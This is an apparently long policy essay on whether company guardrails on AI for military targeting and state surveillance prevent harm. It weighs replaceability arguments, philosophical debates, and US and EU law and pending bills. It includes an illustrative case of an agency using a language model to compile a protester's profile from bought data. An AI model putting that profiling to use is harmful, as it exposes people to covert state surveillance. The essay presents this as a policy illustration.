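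Testing is necessary, but somebody still has to decide which error rate is acceptable. By Abraham's account, the Israeli army tested Lavender, found that about one name in ten was wrong, and then gave officers sweeping approval to use it. If a developer tests its model and publishes the results, they may help a careful army avoid a bad tool, but a careless army may conclude from the same results that the tool is good enough.

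The best reply is that AI can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Albergotti argues that a program could have detected the new walls at Minab, and that a simple internet search could have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A language model could run such a search for every target on a list, a tedious job that people under pressure tend to skip. A company that banned all targeting work, as Anthropic does on its public models, would probably ban this check too.

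Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes so that Maven can flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Analysts also get more information from public sources. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so someone has to act on its warnings. Commanders reportedly bypassed earlier warnings before the Minab strike.

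More accurate strikes also don't guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes a day and 4% hit the wrong target, for four mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army make 1,000 strikes a day, there will be 20 mistakes a day. A faster campaign might still end sooner and kill fewer people overall. Judging the software's effect requires comparing the total number of civilians killed with and without it, which nobody has done for Iran.

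Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which cause some terrible accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison is fair on accuracy, but car companies face strong pressure to fix mistakes. Uber shut down its self-driving programme after a single accident. The US military kept using Maven after Minab, and the people its strikes endanger can't put pressure on it the way customers can on a company.

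### What changes as the models improve

Unreliability may be a good reason for Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare today, but that reason weakens as models improve. If a future model could tell a soldier from a farmer more reliably than a person can, anyone who still wanted the limit would need another argument, perhaps about who is responsible when a machine kills someone.

A more accurate model can make surveillance more dangerous. If a program catches 99% of the 1,000 people a state wants in a country of 10 million, wrongly flagging fewer of the other residents makes the wanted people easier to pick out.

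| Share of other people wrongly flagged | Real targets flagged | Other people flagged | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 99,990 | About 1% |
| 0.1% | 990 | About 10,000 | About 9% |
| 0.01% | 990 | About 1,000 | About 50% |

The least accurate program lets the state frighten people on a large scale, but its list is too long for the police to arrest everyone on it. The most accurate program produces about 2,000 names, few enough for a national police force to visit in a week, and would spare about 99,000 people a mistaken visit. That improvement is plainly good if the 1,000 people the state is looking for are planning bombings, but if they are teachers planning a strike, it could let the state arrest nearly all of them before the strike begins.

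## Estimating the effect when other tools are available

Faulty tools can still do a great deal of harm, and better ones may do more, so guardrails have something to prevent. How much they prevent depends on what a state does after a company turns it away. The argument that states "will do it anyway" has four steps:

1. Powerful states want AI for targeting and surveillance.
2. A state that one company refuses can get an equally good tool elsewhere.
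3. The refusal therefore changes nothing.
4. A restriction that changes nothing is not worth having.

### Where the argument is weak

Powerful states want these tools, but some want them more than others. The Pentagon made the effort to replace Claude on its classified systems, but a county police office that uses a chatbot to save time might not bother to find another one.

The argument relies most heavily on the claim that an equally good tool is available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies use similar reasoning about their own safety measures. As of October 2025, at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety frameworks that took competitors' models into account. Anthropic's framework, for example, said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous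 capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add only a small amount of risk. These frameworks apply the same logic mostly to catastrophes such as biological attacks.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same. Bad actors must know about a competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. An intelligence service certainly knows DeepSeek exists. Switching is easy for someone translating posts, but harder for an army that has built a model into its software. The third condition often fails, since several of the users Anthropic banned had been running a local model alongside Claude.

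Whether a refusal "changes nothing" also depends on what the model is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers measure added risk against inconsistent baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Claude makes an enormous difference to a secret police force that would otherwise pay analysts to read every file, but only a small difference to one that already runs Kimi K3. The right baseline is whatever the force would use if Claude refused, and outsiders rarely know what that is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a downloadable model adds little risk if it only copies abilities already available cheaply elsewhere, but says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the available alternatives. People who say that a refusal changes nothing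 are therefore usually assuming it rather than measuring it.

The last step leaves out two effects that bear on whether a restriction is worth having. Its influence on other companies might justify it even if it prevents no harm directly, and the burden on lawful users might outweigh the harm it does prevent. It helps to have rough estimates of these effects and of the harm prevented.

### A formula for the harm avoided

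For each route by which a state gets a model:

**harm avoided = route's share of harm × share blocked × (1 − share who switch × quality of the substitute)**

"Quality" here means how much harm the substitute can do compared with the tool it replaces. A substitute with a quality of 80% can do 80% as much harm, whatever its benchmark score.

The inputs in the table are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The total harm from states' use of general-purpose models for targeting and surveillance is assumed to be 100.

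| Restriction | Share of harm | Share blocked | Share who switch | Quality of the substitute | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on public accounts | 10 | 80% | 70% | 80% | About 3.5 |
| One supplier's limits on government editions | 50 | 50% | 90% | 95% | About 3.6 |
| A rule binding every supplier of government editions | 50 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 20.5 |

Use through public accounts causes 10 of the 100 units of harm, and the guardrails block 80% of that, or 8 units. But 70% of the blocked use moves to a substitute that does 80% as much harm, which restores 56% (0.7 × 0.8) of the 8 units. The guardrails therefore prevent the other 44%, or about 3.5 units.

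In this example, government editions carry five times as much harm as public ones, yet one supplier's limits avoid hardly any more harm. The limits block 25 units of harmful use, but nearly all of that use moves to another company's model that is nearly as good. If every supplier had to follow the same rule, fewer users could switch, and those who did would have to use a worse tool. The rule would block the same uses but avoid more than five times as much harm as one supplier's limits do.

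The remaining 40 comes from downloaded and state-built models, where a company's guardrails block almost nothing. Together, the guardrails on public accounts and one supplier's limits on government editions prevent about 7 of the 100. That share is small, but it could still mean many people if the total is large.

### Which inputs matter most

The harm avoided comes partly from users who give up and partly from users who switch to a worse tool. On public accounts, users who give up account for 2.4 of the 3.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many users give up. That number is one of the hardest things to find out, because a company can see that a banned user has left but usually can't tell whether they have given up or switched to another tool.

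If the guardrails on public accounts caught everything instead of 80%, the harm avoided would rise only from 3.5 to 4.4. Cutting the share who switch to other tools from 70% to 50% would raise it from 3.5 to 4.8 without blocking any more requests.

The difference is larger for government editions, where nearly everyone switches. Even if one supplier blocked all 50, it would avoid only about 7.3. If it blocked half and only 70% of users switched, it would avoid about 8.4. Switching also explains most of the advantage of a rule that binds every supplier. If only 30% of users switched and substitutes were still 95% as good, such a rule would avoid about 17.9. If 90% still switched but substitutes were only 60% as good, it would avoid 11.5.

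The estimated effect is zero if the guardrail blocks nothing, if states don't use the route it covers, or if every blocked user switches to an equally good tool. For simple reading and sorting, downloadable models are already good enough that the substitute's quality is close to 100% of the blocked model's. A guardrail then helps only to the extent that some users don't switch.

The result can be negative. If everyone moved from the restricted government edition to a tool that did 5% more harm, the restriction would add 1.25 to the total. Users may not have chosen the more powerful tool already, because officials often keep using whatever their department bought until something forces them to look for an alternative. A less accurate substitute could also do more harm if a police force visits everyone on its list and the new program wrongly flags ten times as many people.

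### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats switching as instant. If users of the government edition need six months to replace it, and the estimate covers two years, they would have the substitute for only three-quarters of that time, and the harm avoided would rise from 3.6 to about 9. But this assumes the supplier cuts them off immediately. Google gave the Pentagon about nine months' notice in 2018, and Trump allowed six months for phasing out Claude, so the military could keep working while it looked for a replacement. A supplier has good reasons to give notice, since suddenly removing software during a war could get people killed, but notice removes most of the delay.

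A refusal can also raise the price of the other tools, because when a supplier leaves a market, the remaining suppliers have less reason to keep their prices low. Downloadable models limit how much those suppliers can charge, though a state that runs one still has to pay for computing. If a refusal doubled what a security service paid to process each file, the service could process only half as many on the same budget, even with an equally good model.

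A refusal may also bring a programme into the open, as threat reports and lawsuits have done. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if the government wins, the system is working as intended when officials have to "look authoritarian and suffer bad PR" to force a company to help with mass surveillance. The public then at least has a chance to object.

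The same essay defends Anthropic partly by pointing out that the Pentagon could replace Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google after some tedious integration work, or use Grok instead. That is a good argument against punishing Anthropic, because the Pentagon has less need to coerce a company whose model it can easily replace. But it also weakens the claim that Anthropic's refusal prevented much, since its limits protect people less when the Pentagon can easily switch to another model.

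A company's limits could also lead other suppliers to strengthen or weaken theirs, and this effect could be larger than any number in the table. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in which the least responsible company sets the standard, because the others can cite it to justify lowering their own safeguards. To prevent such a race, OpenAI promises in its framework that if it lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor, it will announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor. A company that keeps its limits gives the others one less excuse to lower theirs, and Anthropic's refusal seems to have helped improve OpenAI's contract. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may also have discouraged other suppliers from refusing.

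### The cost to lawful users

Guardrails also block people who are doing nothing wrong. A reporter investigating a secret police unit might ask a model to match officers' social media accounts to their names, the same kind of request the unit would make about the reporter. Researchers who document air strikes need to work out where a video was filmed and which weapon left the crater.

Little public evidence shows how often guardrails block this kind of work, but even a fairly accurate classifier could block it often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model receives a million requests that look somewhat like surveillance, and 1,000 of them come from state agencies spying on people. A classifier that catches 80% of the spying and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else would stop 800 of the agencies' requests and 19,980 lawful ones, or about 25 lawful requests for each agency request.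 If the agencies switch tools as public users do in the table, blocking those 800 requests has the same benefit as permanently stopping 352, and the classifier blocks about 57 lawful requests for each of those.

The restriction could still be worthwhile, because a lawful user may spend ten minutes rewording a question, while a person the police identify may be imprisoned for years. It is less justified if the blocked request would have exposed the prison.

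Lawful users can also switch to other tools. If a refusal barely hinders a security ministry because good substitutes are free, it should barely hinder a newspaper either. But a ministry can hire someone to set up a downloaded model, while a freelance reporter may have neither the money nor the skills to do so. In that case, the guardrail hinders the reporter more than the ministry, which is the opposite of what the company intended.

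Account monitoring has a drawback even when it blocks nothing, because a reporter with a confidential source may not want company staff to be able to read the conversation. A company could reduce these drawbacks by giving vetted journalists and researchers looser limits, as governments already get. It would then have to decide who counts as a journalist, and it would turn down some people who do real reporting but have no employer to vouch for them.

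### George the chemist

A company might have a moral reason to refuse even if it knew that refusing would prevent no harm. Philosophers have long debated this question.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), imagined a chemist called George who can't find work. George has small children and poor health, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone with no scruples who will probably do the research more energetically.

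Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, seems to imply that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that a person who ignored this would have trouble keeping any commitments of their own. He called this integrity.

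George's case is a stronger argument for staying than the four steps at the start of this section, because his replacement would be worse. A company with some limits might likewise do less harm by keeping a military contract than by leaving it to a company with none. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) develops this idea. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. Similarly, someone in a harmful job makes a difference only if they do more or less harm than their replacement would. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

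Schindler could see what his factories were making and slow them down. Anthropic had much less opportunity to do the job better than its replacement, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude or change the model once it was running. A company that uses this argument should be able to say what it would do differently from the next supplier and how it would know whether that had worked.

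The careers group 80,000 Hours had made replaceability one of its central ideas, but by 2015 it gave the idea less weight, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. One reason was that skilled jobs often stay empty when someone turns them down, because nobody else suitable is available. Similarly, only a handful of companies make the best AI models, so if two or three of them refused, a military could be left with a noticeably worse model.

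### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, took the argument more seriously than Williams did. Glover was a consequentialist, who judged acts by their results. He saw that "someone else will do it" could excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody else will always be willing to do the job. But he did not think a consequentialist could simply dismiss the excuse, because it is sometimes true.

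Glover's main reply was that people who use this argument overlook the side effects of their choices. A scientist who takes a job in weapons research makes the work slightly more respectable among colleagues, while one who refuses on principle makes it slightly less so and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He was especially interested in spirals, where each person's choice affects the next person's. When people stop buying a currency, for example, others lose confidence and stop buying it. Similarly, one company's decision to sell surveillance tools could make it easier for the next company to do the same.

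Williams doubted that such effects could decide George's case, because hardly anyone would notice what George did. He was probably right about an unknown chemist, and Glover conceded that a scientist with little influence and a family to support might be justified in taking the job. But Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Anthropic's refusal was much more like Russell's than George's, because newspapers around the world reported it. The refusal probably had large side effects, but the punishment that followed makes it hard to know whether they encouraged or discouraged others.

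Glover also considered harms that many people cause together. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. By the same reasoning, six companies whose models each did one small part of a surveillance project would each be responsible for a share of the harm it caused. This reasoning doesn't settle cases where another company would do any part that one refused to do.

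That harder case is common among AI suppliers. OpenAI, Google and xAI could each say truthfully that the Pentagon would get a model from the other two. If all three supply one for that reason, the Pentagon gets three models, and each company's excuse is true only because of what the others do. Williams and colleagues compare this to a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. No single mine could have prevented his illness by protecting him, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

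Some people would refuse regardless of the results. Glover named this view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident writer, who said that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way but rejected the principle, because someone who refuses to take part in a wrong may leave others to suffer the consequences. This objection is fair if the replacement would do more harm, as in George's case. It is much weaker if the replacement would do exactly the same harm, because the refusal then leaves only the person who gives up the job worse off.

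### The same argument about arms sales

Politicians often defend arms sales by arguing that the buyer could go elsewhere. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the police "could buy CS gas from the US". The Trump administration made the same argument in 2019, after Congress voted to halt weapons sales to the Saudi and Emirati governments, according to Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth* (2023).

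*If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), a brief from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, explains why the argument in its title is often too simple. Small arms are easy to replace because factories worldwide make similar ones. Switching to a different fighter aircraft requires new spare parts, training and maintenance, and the aircraft may not work with the buyer's other equipment. Among AI tools, one that sorts social media posts is more like a rifle, while a model built into a command system is closer to the aircraft. But the Pentagon could keep its Maven system and replace only the model inside it, which must have been far easier than replacing an air force.

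The brief also suggests that narrow conditions are less likely than a full embargo to drive a buyer away. But Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over its two remaining limits while other suppliers were ready to sign.

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the politicians' defence the "inconsequence argument". He discusses a case by the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a visitor some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but it seems plainly wrong for the visitor to kill him for jellybeans. Christensen notes that an arms dealer, unlike the visitor, makes the same profit even if nobody ever fires the weapons. An AI company selling a general-purpose model could also say that its profit doesn't depend on harmful use, though less convincingly if it had helped to adapt the model for targeting.

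Christensen argues that a sale can do harm even when the buyer would have got the same weapons elsewhere, because the victims may reasonably conclude that the seller does not care what happens to them, and that insult is a further harm. The argument applies better to tear gas than to software, because surveillance is usually secret and people can't feel insulted by a supplier they have never heard of.

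Christensen's practical objection applies more directly to AI. Customers usually choose a supplier because it offers something the others don't, such as a better product or a lower price, so he thinks a seller should presume that its sale will make a difference. To show otherwise, the seller would need to know what the buyer wants and when, and what other suppliers can deliver and at what price. Britain sometimes issues export licences that set no limit on quantity, including one for sending tear gas and other riot-control equipment to Hong Kong in 2015. A government that doesn't know how much it has allowed companies to sell can't plausibly claim that the sales made no difference. An AI company that can't see what a military does with its model is in much the same position.

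## Comparing company guardrails with law

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could switch to ChatGPT and Grok. It can't avoid a law by switching models, because the law applies to the Pentagon itself. If Congress banned the military from compiling profiles of Americans, the ban would apply whether the military used an OpenAI product, a downloaded model, or human analysts.

That is a large advantage over a company's guardrail. But existing rules leave out much of what language models do in targeting and surveillance, and officials can rewrite some of the rules that restrict them.

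### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, and the armed services must test the weapons under realistic conditions.

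The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it also leaves open what level of judgment is appropriate. An officer who approves every target is clearly exercising judgment, but one who sends a swarm of drones to a stretch of coast and lets them choose their targets could claim the same. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military has an urgent need.

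Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*"Autonomy in weapon systems"*) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". A language model that ranks targets for an officer is not a weapon, so the directive has little bearing on decision-support systems such as Maven.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can loosen the directive without asking Congress, because it is the department's own policy.

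President Trump ordered another update to the directive on 5 June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. No announcement of a new version has been widely reported. The order also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which would help the policy keep up with the technology but also give the Pentagon a yearly chance to weaken the policy.

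### Surveillance law and bought data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a judge's warrant before searching. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The amendment offers little or no protection to foreigners abroad.

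The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The FBI has searched this collection without a warrant for messages that particular Americans exchanged with those foreigners.

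These laws mostly restrict how the government obtains information, and the agencies have argued that buying it is different. In a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data sold commercially. Although no statute required it to, the agency limited searches of the American part of its location data, and had given its staff permission to search it only five times in two and a half years.

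Suppose an agency buys a month of location data and picks out 10,000 phones that were near a protest. The broker has replaced names with numbers. One phone is at a house at night and at a school on weekdays. Property records list the owners of the house, and the school's website lists one of them as a teacher. Commercial data adds her age and her car, and her public posts show what she thinks of the president. A language model can match these records and write a page about who she is, whom she meets and which protests she attends.

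The agency bought or looked up every item in the teacher's profile, so its lawyers could argue that it never needed a warrant. A court might disagree, since the Supreme Court in *Carpenter* treated a long record of someone's movements as private even though a company held it. But a court can rule only if somebody brings a case, and the teacher doesn't know the profile exists.

At the speeds Anthropic's testers reported, 12 analysts would take about a year to read 10,000 such files, while 100 copies of a Claude model could finish in about 18 hours. The same law applies in both cases, but it protected people much better when the work was slow.

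Congress has considered closing this gap. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many records that they would otherwise need a court order to get.

### What "any lawful use" leaves to the law

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require any-lawful-use clauses in its AI contracts. Under such a clause, a supplier whose usage policy forbids tracking people without consent could object to the teacher's profile only if the profile were illegal. The contract would therefore allow any surveillance that the law does not prohibit.

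The same is true of weapons. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so a use of AI that broke it might still count as lawful unless the contract also mentioned the Pentagon's policies. Liang adds that Hegseth's order implied the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

Trump's order of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also covers the intelligence agencies. It requires them and the Pentagon to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A military can reasonably object to a supplier being able to shut off its systems. But a classifier that blocks a request also prevents a use, and OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers on the Pentagon's classified network. The memorandum may permit this if the government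 approved the arrangement in advance. If it didn't, officials could cite the memorandum to demand that OpenAI give up one of its main safeguards.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, though an agency can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as applying to companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That interpretation is somewhat broader than the wording, which requires a pattern of conduct, but a supplier's lawyers would probably still advise it not to rely on the narrower reading.

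The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance activities. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* presents this as a ban, while the privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights. EPIC has the better argument, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited and the agencies consider it lawful to buy location data. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but states that it gives nobody a right to sue.

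It replaced a 2024 memorandum from President Biden. The guidance accompanying that memorandum had banned some uses of AI outright, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Biden's rules lasted less than two years, compared with more than six for Google's voluntary pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### What Congress has done

Congress can make rules that a president or defence secretary cannot simply withdraw, but so far it has mostly told the Pentagon to organise itself better. The 2026 defence law created a steering committee on advanced AI and required a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Those steps may help the Pentagon avoid bad models, but they don't restrict how it uses the models it chooses.

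The bills for 2027 are more ambitious. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft, now *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reports that people would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses.

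The record-keeping requirement might be the most useful part. After the strike on the school at Minab, anonymous officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the software had recommended the target or warned against it. If the Pentagon had to keep a record, an investigator with permission to read it could settle the question.

The committee based its rules largely on a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text released by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) sorts systems into two levels, depending on whether a failure would pose little risk to human life or a moderate to high one. This is a sensible way to decide which systems need the most attention, but it doesn't account for harm from systems that work as intended, such as a surveillance program that accurately finds the teacher.

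O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in charge of lethal force. The committee's text calls for systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". But responsibility is not the same as control. An officer who approves a strike after a 20-second check can be fully responsible for it while knowing little about the target. The provision would mainly make it harder for the officer to blame the software afterwards, which could encourage more careful checking.

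The House text has fewer detailed requirements and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it directly covers decision support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the House text's call for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. That description fits Maven well. A stronger law would apply the requirements in the Senate committee's text to the systems the House text covers.

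Other proposals differ in what they cover. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) covers surveillance as well as weapons. Liang finds the Senate committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The Office of Senator Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would include a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can both select and engage targets, so the "or" in the HALO Act would bring in many more systems.

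| Text | Main provisions on targeting and surveillance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's bill | Human supervision and intervention, records of target selection, no AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Approved in committee in June 2026 |
| House text | Guidelines for AI that recommends targets, which the Pentagon would write | Committee approval in June, and the full House had passed its bill by mid-October |
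| Gillibrand's bill | Heightened-risk category that includes lethal targeting support and "homeland-facing surveillance" | Separate bill |
| Schiff's bill | Broader definition of an autonomous weapon | Separate bill |
| Compromise text | Only modest AI measures in its procurement and research titles, with the survival of the Senate's human-control rules unconfirmed | Awaiting votes on 8 December 2026 |

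By 15 October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defence authorization bill, but the Senate's version was still the one from committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The latest text is the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed on 8 December. According to Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, it meets Trump's request for defence spending except for an extra $350 billion.

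The bill's sections on procurement and research include a pilot programme for protecting AI systems' data and requirements for how much autonomy unmanned ships must have. Neither sets a general rule on human control of weapons. If negotiators kept the Senate committee's rules, they are in a later part of the bill, and relying on them would be premature until the final law confirms that they were kept.

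A provision approved in committee can still be dropped before it becomes law, especially if only one chamber included it. Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* reported on 9 December that negotiators were expected to drop a plan for military cooperation with Israel, though both the Senate committee's bill and the House's had included it.

### Europe's exclusions

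The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover a French army program that ranks targets, or an intelligence service's use of a model to read people's messages. The Act would cover police use of the same model to investigate burglaries.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other physical features. It allows exceptions for finding missing people and kidnapping victims, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Police who use an exception normally need approval from a court or an independent authority, and their country must have passed a law that allows it.

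Police can still identify people from recorded video. The Act generally requires them to get authorisation for this too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that rule and others for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

The Act also bans predictions that someone will commit a crime if they are based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force that combines a profile with some fact about the person's conduct may fall outside the ban. This exception is sensible when a detective has real evidence, but a security office could also use it as a pretext for profiling.

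European governments also have obligations under human rights law. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had to authorise it. The court accepted bulk interception in principle, so its ruling led to better supervision rather than a ban.

### The UN talks and export controls

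Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The most popular approach would ban autonomous weapons that can't be used legally under the laws of war and regulate the rest.

In November 2025, 156 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it. The negotiators' mandate ran until a review conference scheduled for November 2026, but no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of that year. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and it would probably not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person formally approves the targets they suggest.

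Export controls restrict the seller rather than the army or police force that wants the tool. Since 2021, EU companies have needed a licence to export surveillance technology that is not on the usual control lists if their government tells them the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The rule covers products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. A platform that profiles dissidents could be covered, but a general-purpose model almost certainly would not be.

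Export controls on software also tend to exempt anything already public. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it left out open-weight models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Such an exemption is hard to avoid because officials can't recall a file that anyone can copy, but export law then misses open-weight models, as company guardrails do.

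### Who should set the limits

The argument for leaving military limits to governments is that they are accountable to voters, who can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. The White House memorandum describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the troops.

The principle would also protect people from suppliers whose politics they dislike. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal would object to Musk's, but a rule that lets suppliers decide which operations to support would allow both.

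Defenders of company limits reply that declining to sell is not the same as making policy. A printer who refuses to print a ministry's leaflets has not vetoed its campaign, because the ministry can hire another printer. This reply is weaker if the refusing company is far ahead of its competitors, because the government may then have to give up the operation, which makes the refusal look more like a veto.

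Another defence of company limits is that they fill gaps in the law. Congress has never voted to let the Pentagon use AI to build profiles of Americans from bought data. Hegseth insists on "any lawful use", but the officials who decide what is lawful are mostly the Pentagon's own lawyers. The dispute is therefore often between a company and a department judging its own powers, without the involvement of elected legislators.

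It is hard to tell why the Senate let the bill on bought data die. It may have been busy, or enough senators may have thought the agencies needed the data. If they did, a company that bans the practice is enforcing a rule that Congress chose not to pass. The company is entitled to do that for its own product, but its ban is a poor permanent substitute for a law because a company can drop its limits without a vote, as Google did.

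Some in Congress want to take the decision back. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued that the 2027 law should include robust limits. If Congress passed such limits, a supplier could accept an any-lawful-use clause with much less risk, because the law would already prohibit the worst uses.

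Until then, an independent inspector inside the government could use the model's logs to check whether officials were following a supplier's written limits. This would not give the company the power to shut the model off.

### Secrecy and enforcement

The FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702 show what such an inspector can achieve. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had searched the database improperly more than 278,000 times. Some searches were for people arrested at protests, and one covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI changed its software's default settings and required more approvals, its searches for Americans fell by more than 90% within a year.

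Government reviewers could find the abusive searches because they had the search logs. Anthropic doesn't have equivalent logs for Claude Gov, so it could not have found similar abuse however strict its usage policy was. But the law did not prevent the searches, and the public learned of them only afterwards.

Secrecy makes it hard for the people affected to enforce the law. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 but could not show that the government was intercepting their messages, because the list of targets was secret. The Supreme Court dismissed the case for lack of that proof. Weapons reviews have the same problem. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any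 particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews ever stop one.

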